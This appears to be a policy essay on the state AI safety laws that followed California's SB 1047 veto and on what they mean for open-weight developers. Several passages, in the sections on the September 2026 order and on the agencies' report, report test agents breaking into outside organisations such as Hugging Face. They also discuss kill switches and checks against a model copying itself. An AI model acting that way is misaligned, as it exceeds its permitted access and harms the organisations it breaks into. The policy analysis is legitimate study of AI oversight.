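California adopted a narrower AI safety law exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois followed. The new laws kept SB 1047's main computing threshold and its requirement that developers publish safety plans, but left out most of what open developers had objected to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their tests and broke into other organisations' systems, and Newsom asked his agencies to reconsider outside audits and the "kill switch".

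### The expert group's report

The academics whom Newsom had chosen on the day of the veto released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage the risks of their models and outsiders check those disclosures. In its announcement, the Governor of California's office (2025) presented the report as the kind of empirical analysis Newsom had found missing from SB 1047.

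The group treated thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It thought computing power was the best of the available cost-based measures, but preferred to combine it with others. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a measure that stopped working. It was wary of thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its headcount, because a small firm can build an influential model. SB 53, the law that followed, nonetheless used one such feature, the company's revenue.

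Disclosure rules suit open developers much better than SB 1047's duties did, because a company can publish a safety plan without controlling other people's copies of its model. Outsiders can also check some claims about an open model more easily, since they can download and test it, though they can't tell from the weights how carefully the company worked before release.

### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in January 2025. The bill originally covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, and he added the safety rules after the expert group reported. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it narrower than SB 1047 and said it took a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

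Later amendments narrowed it further. A second analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed several changes that Wiener had made to meet opponents' concerns:

- He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- He raised the annual revenue at which a company counted as a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million.
- He excluded models below the computing threshold.
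- He removed the Attorney General's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation.

The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, close to the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

The law applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that train one and earn more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. According to the California Legislature's official digest, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties, mainly publishing basic information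 and reporting serious incidents.

SB 53 is close to the "safety core" Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but without the shared liability Anthropic wanted for companies with bad protocols. The law also adopted the 15-day reporting deadline Anthropic asked for, with an exception for imminent danger to life.

Open developers gained most from what the law leaves out. It contains no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no requirement to put safeguards on copies that other people hold. A developer must still consider how its model might contribute to a disaster, and anyone reading its framework can see whether it took seriously the risk that others might remove its safeguards. But the law does not penalise a company for assessing these risks poorly. Even the rule on securing weights covers only unreleased weights.

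In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need more legislation. Many open models fit that description, although the finding does not mention open weights. The finding preserves the idea behind SB 1047's abandoned performance clause but imposes no duties.

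### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a bill much closer to SB 1047, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. That version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have set them at 10% and 30% of a model's training cost, which gives the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train.

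If the June text had become law unchanged, its ban on unreasonable risk would have left Meta's lawyers with much the same decision about publishing weights as SB 1047 would have. The technology industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides settled on a version based on SB 53. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and its sponsors introduced the agreed amendments in January 2026. These removed the ban on release, replaced the $100 million spending test with $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

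New York's law remained stricter than California's in some respects. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, as under SB 1047, and must describe their safety measures "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their approach. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance, funded by large developers. SB 1047's critics had attacked a similar body, the Frontier Model Division, partly because it could charge developers fees. The New York office should worry open-source contributors less, since it charges only companies above the revenue threshold. An exemption for accredited universities doing academic research protects some of the academics who campaigned against SB 1047.

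Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes Illinois and New York as states inspired by SB 53. Its advisory group included Dean Ball, one of SB 1047's earliest critics. The report also treats some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies these laws should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

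### What the laws mean for someone who publishes weights

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the Californian and New York laws.

| | SB 1047, enrolled (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or does a large enough fine-tune of one | Anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Companies that train such a model and have over $500 million in yearly revenue |
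| Modified models | Developer must test for other people's modifications and take reasonable care to safeguard modified copies | New report when the developer deploys a substantially modified version | New report when the developer deploys a substantially modified version |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required; framework covers the use of outside evaluators | None required; framework covers the use of outside evaluators |
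| Liability for harm | Attorney General could seek damages if a developer broke its duties | No new liability for the harm itself | No new right for victims to sue |
| Maximum penalties | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The company in the earlier example spends $200 million on computing to train a model, at an illustrative price of $1 per 10^18 operations, and publishes the weights. If it earns more than $500 million a year, the California and New York laws both apply in full, so it must publish its framework, follow it, and issue a report when it releases the model. If it earns less, as a young start-up or charity might, New York's law does not apply and California's requires much less. SB 1047 would have treated the company the same in either case, because it was based on what the company spent on the model.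 A revenue test puts less burden on public bodies and charities that train models.

A firm that downloaded a model's weights and spent $35 million fine-tuning them would have become a developer under SB 1047. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it counts fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model. Probably only the firm's own computing counts, because the definition of a developer depends on how much computing the person has used. If the original company's computing were added, even a hobbyist who fine-tuned a downloaded copy would have made a new frontier model. The firm used 3.5 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. At this price it would need to spend more than $100 million to qualify, and most of the duties would apply only if it also had $500 million in revenue.

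The act can cover a fine-tuner, but only one that does about as much work as the company that trained the original model. This suits nearly everyone who builds on open models, but it also means that no developer has to test a version fine-tuned with less work. SB 1047 had at least tried to divide that responsibility between the original developer and the fine-tuner.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in what the state can do after a disaster. If terrorists designed a weapon with help from a copy of a company's model that hobbyists had fine-tuned, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue the company for damages, provided it had broken its duties under the bill. Under SB 53, the state can fine the company for failing to publish its safety framework or follow it, for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or for not reporting an incident. A company that published a weak framework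 and followed it would have broken none of these rules. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, but they would face the same difficulties of proof as in 2024.

The incident reporting requirement is less clear for open models. A catastrophe that a frontier model helps cause counts as a critical safety incident, and the developer must report incidents it discovers. But the developer of an open model may learn about an incident from the news, and may not know whether the model involved was its own, a light fine-tune of it, or something built from several models.

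### Where the 2024 campaigners stood

Meta dropped its opposition, and after Newsom signed SB 53, a company spokesman called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. In its 2024 letter, Meta had objected to liability for copies it could not control, and the new law did not impose that liability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported New York's law after Hochul signed it.

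Andreessen Horowitz remained a critic. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but still regulated how companies develop AI and could entrench the biggest firms. He also worried that start-ups would have to deal with a different law in every state, which was the part of the firm's 2024 case that did not depend on open weights. Anjney Midha, who had led the firm's public argument against SB 1047, attacked the RAISE Act in June 2025, saying it would weaken the United States against its rivals. The firm also helped fund a political network that later targeted Bores.

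The revenue threshold also weakened the start-up argument, though less completely. A start-up with little revenue but enough investment to train a frontier model still has some duties in California. Most of them require it to publish facts about its model, a modest burden for a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars or more on training.

By 2026 the open-source argument had a more suitable target in Washington, a possible federal attempt to ban or limit open-weight models, prompted by alarm about Chinese models. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, described an open letter against it that the chipmaker Nvidia organised in July. Most of the industry signed. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had become news, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick thought Anthropic opposed a ban in name only, since it wanted restrictions on the things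 that made open models useful.

In 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that the balance between open and closed models was a matter for federal authorities. Two years later, those authorities were considering restricting models based on where they came from. This was more direct than anything in SB 1047, which had no such restrictions.

### Auditors that nobody has to hire

In 2026, Newsom signed two laws that lay the groundwork for AI audits. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* called it the first of its kind in the country. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. But companies do not have to use these auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom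 orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

SB 1047 would have required audits before any standards for auditors existed, as a16z had complained. Setting those standards first partly answers that objection. An open developer might find a voluntary audit before release worth paying for, because it would provide evidence that the developer took care if someone later sued over a modified copy.

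### The order of September 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which had lobbied Wiener on behalf of open developers. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests. In each case, the damage came from systems the companies were running themselves, not from open models.

SB 53 handled break-ins badly. Its definition of a reportable incident depends mainly on death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called on California to strengthen SB 53.

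On 18 September Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters, he wanted advice on four things:

1. how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies;
2. how to require independent verification of the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53;
3. how to require a kill switch;
4. which other incidents companies should have to report, including "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the hackings.

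SB 1047 had contained versions of the first three and a wider definition of an incident that included a model acting on its own. Wiener welcomed the order, saying he was glad to see "the strong AI safety framework I laid out in 2024" still guiding policy. He had a point about the contents, but the open-source objections concerned a different problem. Newsom was responding to companies that had lost control of their own systems, while open developers had complained in 2024 about being held responsible for systems they had never controlled.

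In November, without SB 1047 in force, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026). Wiener had argued in 2024 that developers already faced liability under existing law, and the case will test part of that claim. It will be less relevant to open models because OpenAI ran the agents itself.

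### What the agencies recommended

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is 85 pages long and dated 16 November. Newsom announced it two days later. The outside experts who advised on it were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, none of whom had helped lead the 2025 group. Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead it, was by then Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation.

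CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* listed the main proposals. Independent auditors would test models under state licences that could be revoked. State officials might also decide which auditor examined which company, because auditors who depend on companies for work have reason to please them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

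Several other proposals restored or exceeded what SB 1047 had contained. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, less than the 72 hours that Anthropic had thought too short in 2024. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors, as in the enrolled bill, and also former employees. A surcharge on auditors' fees would pay for CalCompute. The agencies also proposed a new power to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

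The shutdown proposal goes well beyond SB 1047, which left shutdown orders to the courts even in its July 2024 text. Under the proposal, state officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in force in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

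The effect of such an order on open-weight models would depend on when it came. Before release, it could stop the training or use of a dangerous model, whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights. After release, it would reach the developer's own servers but not a copy on a private server in another country. It might also reach copies in commercial data centres, because the agencies want companies to prepare their shutdown plans with cloud providers. Those copies matter for the largest open models, which few people can run at home.

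According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*California moves to take the AI off switch from companies*), the agencies conceded that models already deployed on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and said that a complete shutdown should be a last resort.

That concession leaves developers of open models with an old question about which copies a shutdown requirement covers. The agencies want developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A company could publish a covered model's weights and still comply if the law applied only to copies under its control, as the enrolled SB 1047 did, but not if it applied to every copy. The February 2024 version of SB 1047 had the same ambiguity, which remained until the summer. Al Bayan also describes tests to make sure that a model cannot copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests are sensible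 for a closed model, but the developer of an open model invites people to copy it.

It is also uncertain who would have to meet the proposed baseline standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that they would apply to "all AI companies". Anadolu reports that they would apply to major developers of advanced models, which fits the rest of the proposals better. Small publishers of open models would have good reason to object to the broader version, since neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 covered them.

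Supporters of the plan can say that it fits the recent evidence, because the incidents involved closed models that a company could have switched off. Its weakness is that open models catch up quickly. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argued that the safety debate had paid surprisingly little attention to open-weight models. He cited an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best of them were four to seven months behind the best closed models at carrying out cyberattacks. If that gap holds, California could halt a closed model because of its hacking ability, and an open model with similar ability could be online within a year. Most of the strongest open models came from China, so a Californian rule on release would not necessarily have stopped them from being published.

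This supports Lofgren and Eshoo's argument in the 2024 dispute that a state law cannot keep dangerous weights away from Californians. But it also strengthens the case for testing open models before release, in any country, because an emergency order afterwards would come too late.

### No special session

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them. In September, Newsom had suggested a special session, and bills passed there could take effect sooner than ordinary legislation. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, he said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the bills and wanted lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he left office. He told reporters that his successor would probably get the bills passed anyway, but five or six months later.

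Every pending bill died when the legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November. The new legislature was due to meet for an hour or two on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW for *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that a special session before 4 January was unlikely.

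By 1 December Newsom had changed his approach. He said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). He did not name the four lawmakers who had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and McNerney had proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom now thought that if anyone called a special session, it would be Becerra.

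Becerra has called the agencies' report a starting point and promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. Voters elected Wiener to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, so he will not be in Sacramento to write that law, but he has promised to introduce his own AI safety bill in Congress.

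## Lessons each side drew, and how their predictions have held up

SB 1047's opponents won in 2024, but several of them thought they had come too close to losing, and they built a permanent political operation. Its supporters returned with a less demanding bill. Events since the veto bear on some of the predictions both sides made.

### The opponents' lessons

In his letter after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Andrew Ng warned that open source had come closer to "taking a major blow than many people realize", and wished that the bill had never reached the governor. The votes support his warning, since opponents never came near defeating SB 1047 on the floor of either house and its fate depended on Newsom.

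In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, August 2025), two a16z partners who had led the campaign discussed how the debate had caught technologists off guard. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, gave a fuller explanation the following month in the a16z podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. He said that well-funded groups linked to effective altruism had spent ten years influencing think tanks and legislators, and that a16z's policy staff had jobs because "we are playing catch up".

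Wiener remembers it differently. In an October 2025 *Scaling Laws* interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said he had texted a link to his 2023 outline to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it. "It was like you could hear a pin drop," he said. He also said he sent a draft of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it, and that some told him it looked reasonable. He wouldn't name them, so nobody can check that claim. But the outline was public for months before the bill appeared, so opponents who felt ambushed in May 2024 had had time to read it.

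Martin Casado said in December 2024 that he wanted academics and technologists to inform policymakers from then on. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) reports that he still thought SB 1047 was the worst of the year's AI proposals because it made developers liable. He said such liability was "maybe" worth trying for AI, but that it would break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared with him, had counted 120 federal proposals and 600 more in 45 states. She wanted lawmakers to study the risks, require more transparency and monitor harms after release. Fei-Fei Li had signed Song's proposal, and the expert group Li helped lead recommended something similar in June 2025.

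Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) stayed involved in AI policy. It had launched its "Little Tech Agenda" in July 2024, in the middle of the SB 1047 campaign, and Matt Perault joined in November as its head of AI policy. Perault said the agenda had made him notice who was missing from policy meetings. Many of the start-ups he works with have no lawyer, policy staff or communications staff, so nobody there has time to follow a bill. He complained that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate", when a16z wants the state to enforce consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law against people who misuse AI.

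That is a reasonable account of why small companies need a representative, but it does not show that the firm became more careful about what it told them. In *The Precautionary Empire*, published in September 2025, McCune (2025) still listed "banning open source" among SB 1047's obligations and wrote that the legislature had passed the bill "with nearly unanimous support". The enrolled version did not ban open source, and the final votes were 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. His claim that "some versions" reached beyond the technology giants was better supported, because the February text had no cost threshold.

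### From one bill to a national campaign

In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would put $100 million towards AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, listed the investor Ron Conway among its backers. Some of SB 1047's supporters suspected Conway of swaying Newsom.

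Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, a16z's founders, gave $12.5 million each, together about half of the $50.8 million that Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported in January. By mid-April they had added another $25 million, and the super PAC had more than $51 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) explained that the effort was modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections.

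SB 1047 was one of several reasons for this effort. McCune used the bill as his leading example of overreach when he explained why a16z had built a political programme. But he also traced the programme to a meeting with Biden administration officials, who he said expected only two or three companies to compete in AI, and to that administration's treatment of cryptocurrency. The firm would probably have spent heavily on politics even if Wiener had never introduced a bill. The campaign against SB 1047 had shown that a governor could still stop a bill that had passed easily, and how much trouble one state could cause.

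The network therefore wanted federal law to pre-empt, or override, state law. Its advocacy arm spent millions promoting a "uniform national approach", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against an attempt associated with Senator Ted Cruz to stop states regulating AI. Wiener criticised the attempt because it put no federal rules in place of the states' rules. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation, but SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. By then the White House had proposed a national framework, which a16z's policy staff discussed in *Catching up on the current moment* alongside the states' continuing role.

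The firm's legal argument also changed. Its 2024 letter to Wiener relied on courts to weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complained that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". If they are right, the constitutional objection to SB 1047 would have been hard to win in court, which would help explain why the firm's allies put so much money into Congress.

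Whether a single national rule helps open developers depends on its contents. The possible federal limits on open-weight models that alarmed the industry in July 2026 would have applied in every state, so developers could not have avoided them by working in a different one.

### The supporters' lessons

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had expected "a typical tech regulation bill", with some opposition and some negotiation. He found the fight "exceptionally painful" and lost supporters over it. He thought opponents, out of fear, and supporters, out of hope, had both described a bigger bill than the one he wrote. He recalled support "pushing 80%" in polling that included the joint survey by supporters and opponents, though that survey had found 62%.

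Wiener did not concede that he should have consulted open-model developers before drafting SB 1047. He said he had been open with everyone and had made large amendments in response to the open-source community. But the people he remembered contacting in 2023 were mostly investors and senior technology people, and the amendments on shutdown and fine-tuning came after the Senate had passed the bill. Talking earlier to someone who published weights would probably have exposed the problem with shutting down "all copies" of a model. He handled SB 53 differently, starting with the parts of SB 1047 he considered least controversial and leaving the safety rules until the governor's expert group had reported. By his count, two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047 and one was more sympathetic.

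Two outside observers, Kohler and Klaus (2024), wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that SB 1047 became a "lightning rod" partly because of its first version. That version contained perjury penalties, which they called "arguably extraneous", and unfamiliar legal language that could have greatly affected open models. The perjury clause let opponents talk of jail and added little, since the state could have fined a company for a false statement. SB 53 relies on civil penalties. Like Wiener, Kohler and Klaus thought that developers already faced liability under existing law. They concluded that future debates should focus more on what careful developers do and less on whether liability should exist.

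Wiener said SB 1047 was "a liability law" and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 became a transparency law. He confirmed that a company with no safety policy could comply by saying so, and he was counting on embarrassment to make this rare. Embarrassment may deter a company whose customers and employees care about its reputation, but it would have less effect on a small laboratory that publishes a model's weights and has few paying customers.

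Some supporters were more interested in finding new allies than in making further concessions. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign, thought the opponents had won because they had spent decades cultivating politicians. The post considered an alliance with unions and the socialist left, whose magazines had covered the bill more favourably than the author expected. Dean Ball had advised splitting the bill into separate measures, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. The post replied that supporters had already watered the bill down and "Big Tech just ignored the concessions", and questioned whether any opponents would be won over by weakening it a little more.

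Meta dropped its opposition once the liability provisions were gone, and Anthropic, which had only half supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Ball's advice therefore worked better than the supporters expected, although a16z still criticized the law, even though it met most of the firm's stated complaints about penalties. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who thought opponents would regret killing a narrow bill, had predicted that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", a reference to the actors' union, but it was even narrower than SB 1047.

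Zvi Mowshowitz did better in the same post, where he listed ways Newsom might change his mind. One was that "particular AI incidents" could make it no longer worthwhile for Newsom to care so much about certain interests. Newsom ordered his agencies to reconsider audits and a kill switch in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

By February 2026 Wiener was defending SB 53 as a model for the whole country. At a conference in Washington he called it "absurd" and "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He said it was too early to judge a law that had been in force for a month, and predicted that outside audits could return under California's next governor. He was nearly right, since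 Newsom himself revived them before leaving office, though no legislature has yet made them compulsory. In May his campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) called him the first American legislator to "take on Big Tech and pass sweeping AI guardrails", though the Assembly's own staff had called the law light-touch.

### Did the thresholds reach start-ups?

In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. The firm was right that models would soon pass 10^26 operations in training. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public evidence, put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at several times that figure. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, probably passed it too, and other large laboratories have very probably followed. These are all estimates, because most leading companies do not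 publish their training compute.

The early arrivals, OpenAI and xAI, were privately funded start-ups, but each had raised billions of dollars, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had supported the bill. Neither company released its model with open weights. DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model that caused the most excitement that winter, was far below the bill's thresholds. Its Chinese developer estimated the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, roughly an eighteenth of the bill's $100 million minimum.

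Cheaper computing also made the bill's minimum training cost harder to reach. At 25 cents per 10^18 operations, a quarter of the illustrative price used earlier, a start-up could train a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and have no obligations under the bill.

The firm's own policy staff stopped describing the problem as the number of companies covered. In the Little Tech podcast, Perault said people kept reassuring him that a proposal applied to only "three or five companies", or five to seven. He objected to the idea of a market in which so few companies build at the frontier, rather than replying that many start-ups would soon be covered too. That objection is fair, but it differs from the one in the 2024 letter and is hard to reconcile with it.

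### Meta without SB 1047

Meta warned in June 2024 that liability for other people's modifications would stop companies from publishing their models. Newsom's veto kept California from imposing that liability, and the laws that followed did not impose it either, so Meta's later conduct shows what the company chose to do without it.

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it did not release. In a letter that July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligent systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. A year earlier he had explained why publishing models was good business for Meta. After the letter, anyone building on Llama had to allow for Meta deciding case by case which models to release.

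SB 1047 would not have stopped the April release. Scout has 17 billion active parameters, the weights it uses for any one token, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

That is about a twenty-fifth of the threshold, and Maverick used less. Meta could have published both without owing the state a single document.

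Meta became more cautious about open weights without SB 1047, so a liability law was not needed to make it hold a model back. The campaign's 2024 warning may still have been right. Michaël Trazzi, who spent months interviewing both sides for a film about the bill, concluded in *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* (2025) that the duty of reasonable care would have discouraged Meta from releasing weights. That duty might have made the company cautious earlier, or about more models. Some legal risk also remained in 2025, since New York's legislature had passed a bill with a similar ban on unreasonable risk the month before Zuckerberg's letter.

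Trazzi was less sympathetic to opponents' claims about kill switches on open models, which he said were already false when opponents made them. He is right about the claims made in August 2024 but too harsh on those made in the spring, when the bill's text was ambiguous. At a party celebrating the veto, he also met many founders who were sincerely worried about open source.

### Small models and large ones

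Newsom wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the largest. Ashwinee Panda, whose comment Mowshowitz reprinted, called this "remarkably prescient". Panda expected small models to start showing dangerous abilities as more people copied the large laboratories' method of distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Supporters thought the risk would concentrate in the largest models, and wrote the bill accordingly.

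Evidence since then partly supports each side. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Its October 2025 estimate, using a broader index of capabilities, was about three months on average. The methods differ, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyberattacks falls between Epoch's two figures. DeepSeek's training cost shows that some of the models catching up are cheap enough to have escaped SB 1047, as Newsom feared.

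But new abilities still tend to appear first in the most expensive closed models, and the break-ins of 2026 came from systems of that kind. Testing those models would have given the state a few months' warning of what open models would soon be able to do. The figures also cover only general models and hacking, so they do not show that a small specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, has become more dangerous than a large general one, which was the more worrying half of Newsom's claim.

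### What the stock market made of it

Opponents predicted that the bill would severely damage the AI industry, and investors stood to lose money if they were right. On the first trading day after the veto, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index, according to Astral Codex Ten. A prediction market had put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33% the day before, so the veto should have raised prices by about a third of the loss investors expected from the bill. An expected loss of 30% would have meant a rise of about 10%, but an expected loss of 3% would have meant a rise of only about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily price changes.

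Mowshowitz also found no visible reaction on 17 September, when Newsom spoke of a chilling effect and the bill's odds on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%. He acknowledged that a possible disruption to supplies of the quartz used in chipmaking complicated the comparison after the veto.

This is good evidence against the predictions of devastation, but much weaker evidence about open models. Mowshowitz pointed out that Meta's shareholders might have welcomed a reason to stop giving models away. Share prices also don't measure what free models are worth to a university laboratory or a hobbyist.

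### Predictions that the veto put out of reach

Ion Stoica predicted that foreign open models would overtake American ones if the bill passed. Chinese models took the lead even though it didn't pass, although the law might have made this happen sooner.

Several other predictions depended on the bill taking effect, and no later event can settle them:

- whether Meta or anyone else would have withheld a covered model because of liability for modified copies;
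- whether companies would have left California, or investors stopped funding start-ups there;
- whether developers could have tested a covered model well enough to publish its weights, as supporters believed;
- whether the bill would have prevented a catastrophe, or even one of the break-ins of 2026.

The last of these weakens the supporters' case. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said the veto left everyone "less safe". SB 1047's yearly audits would have begun in January 2026. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure, or might have checked only the paperwork and missed the problem.

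In August 2024, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse could come within one to three years, a period that doesn't end until August 2027. The July break-ins don't confirm the estimate, because no outsider had misused the models.

No one will learn how a court would have interpreted "reasonable care" for a company that had published its weights. That interpretation, which would have required a lawsuit, mattered more to open developers than any other part of the bill.
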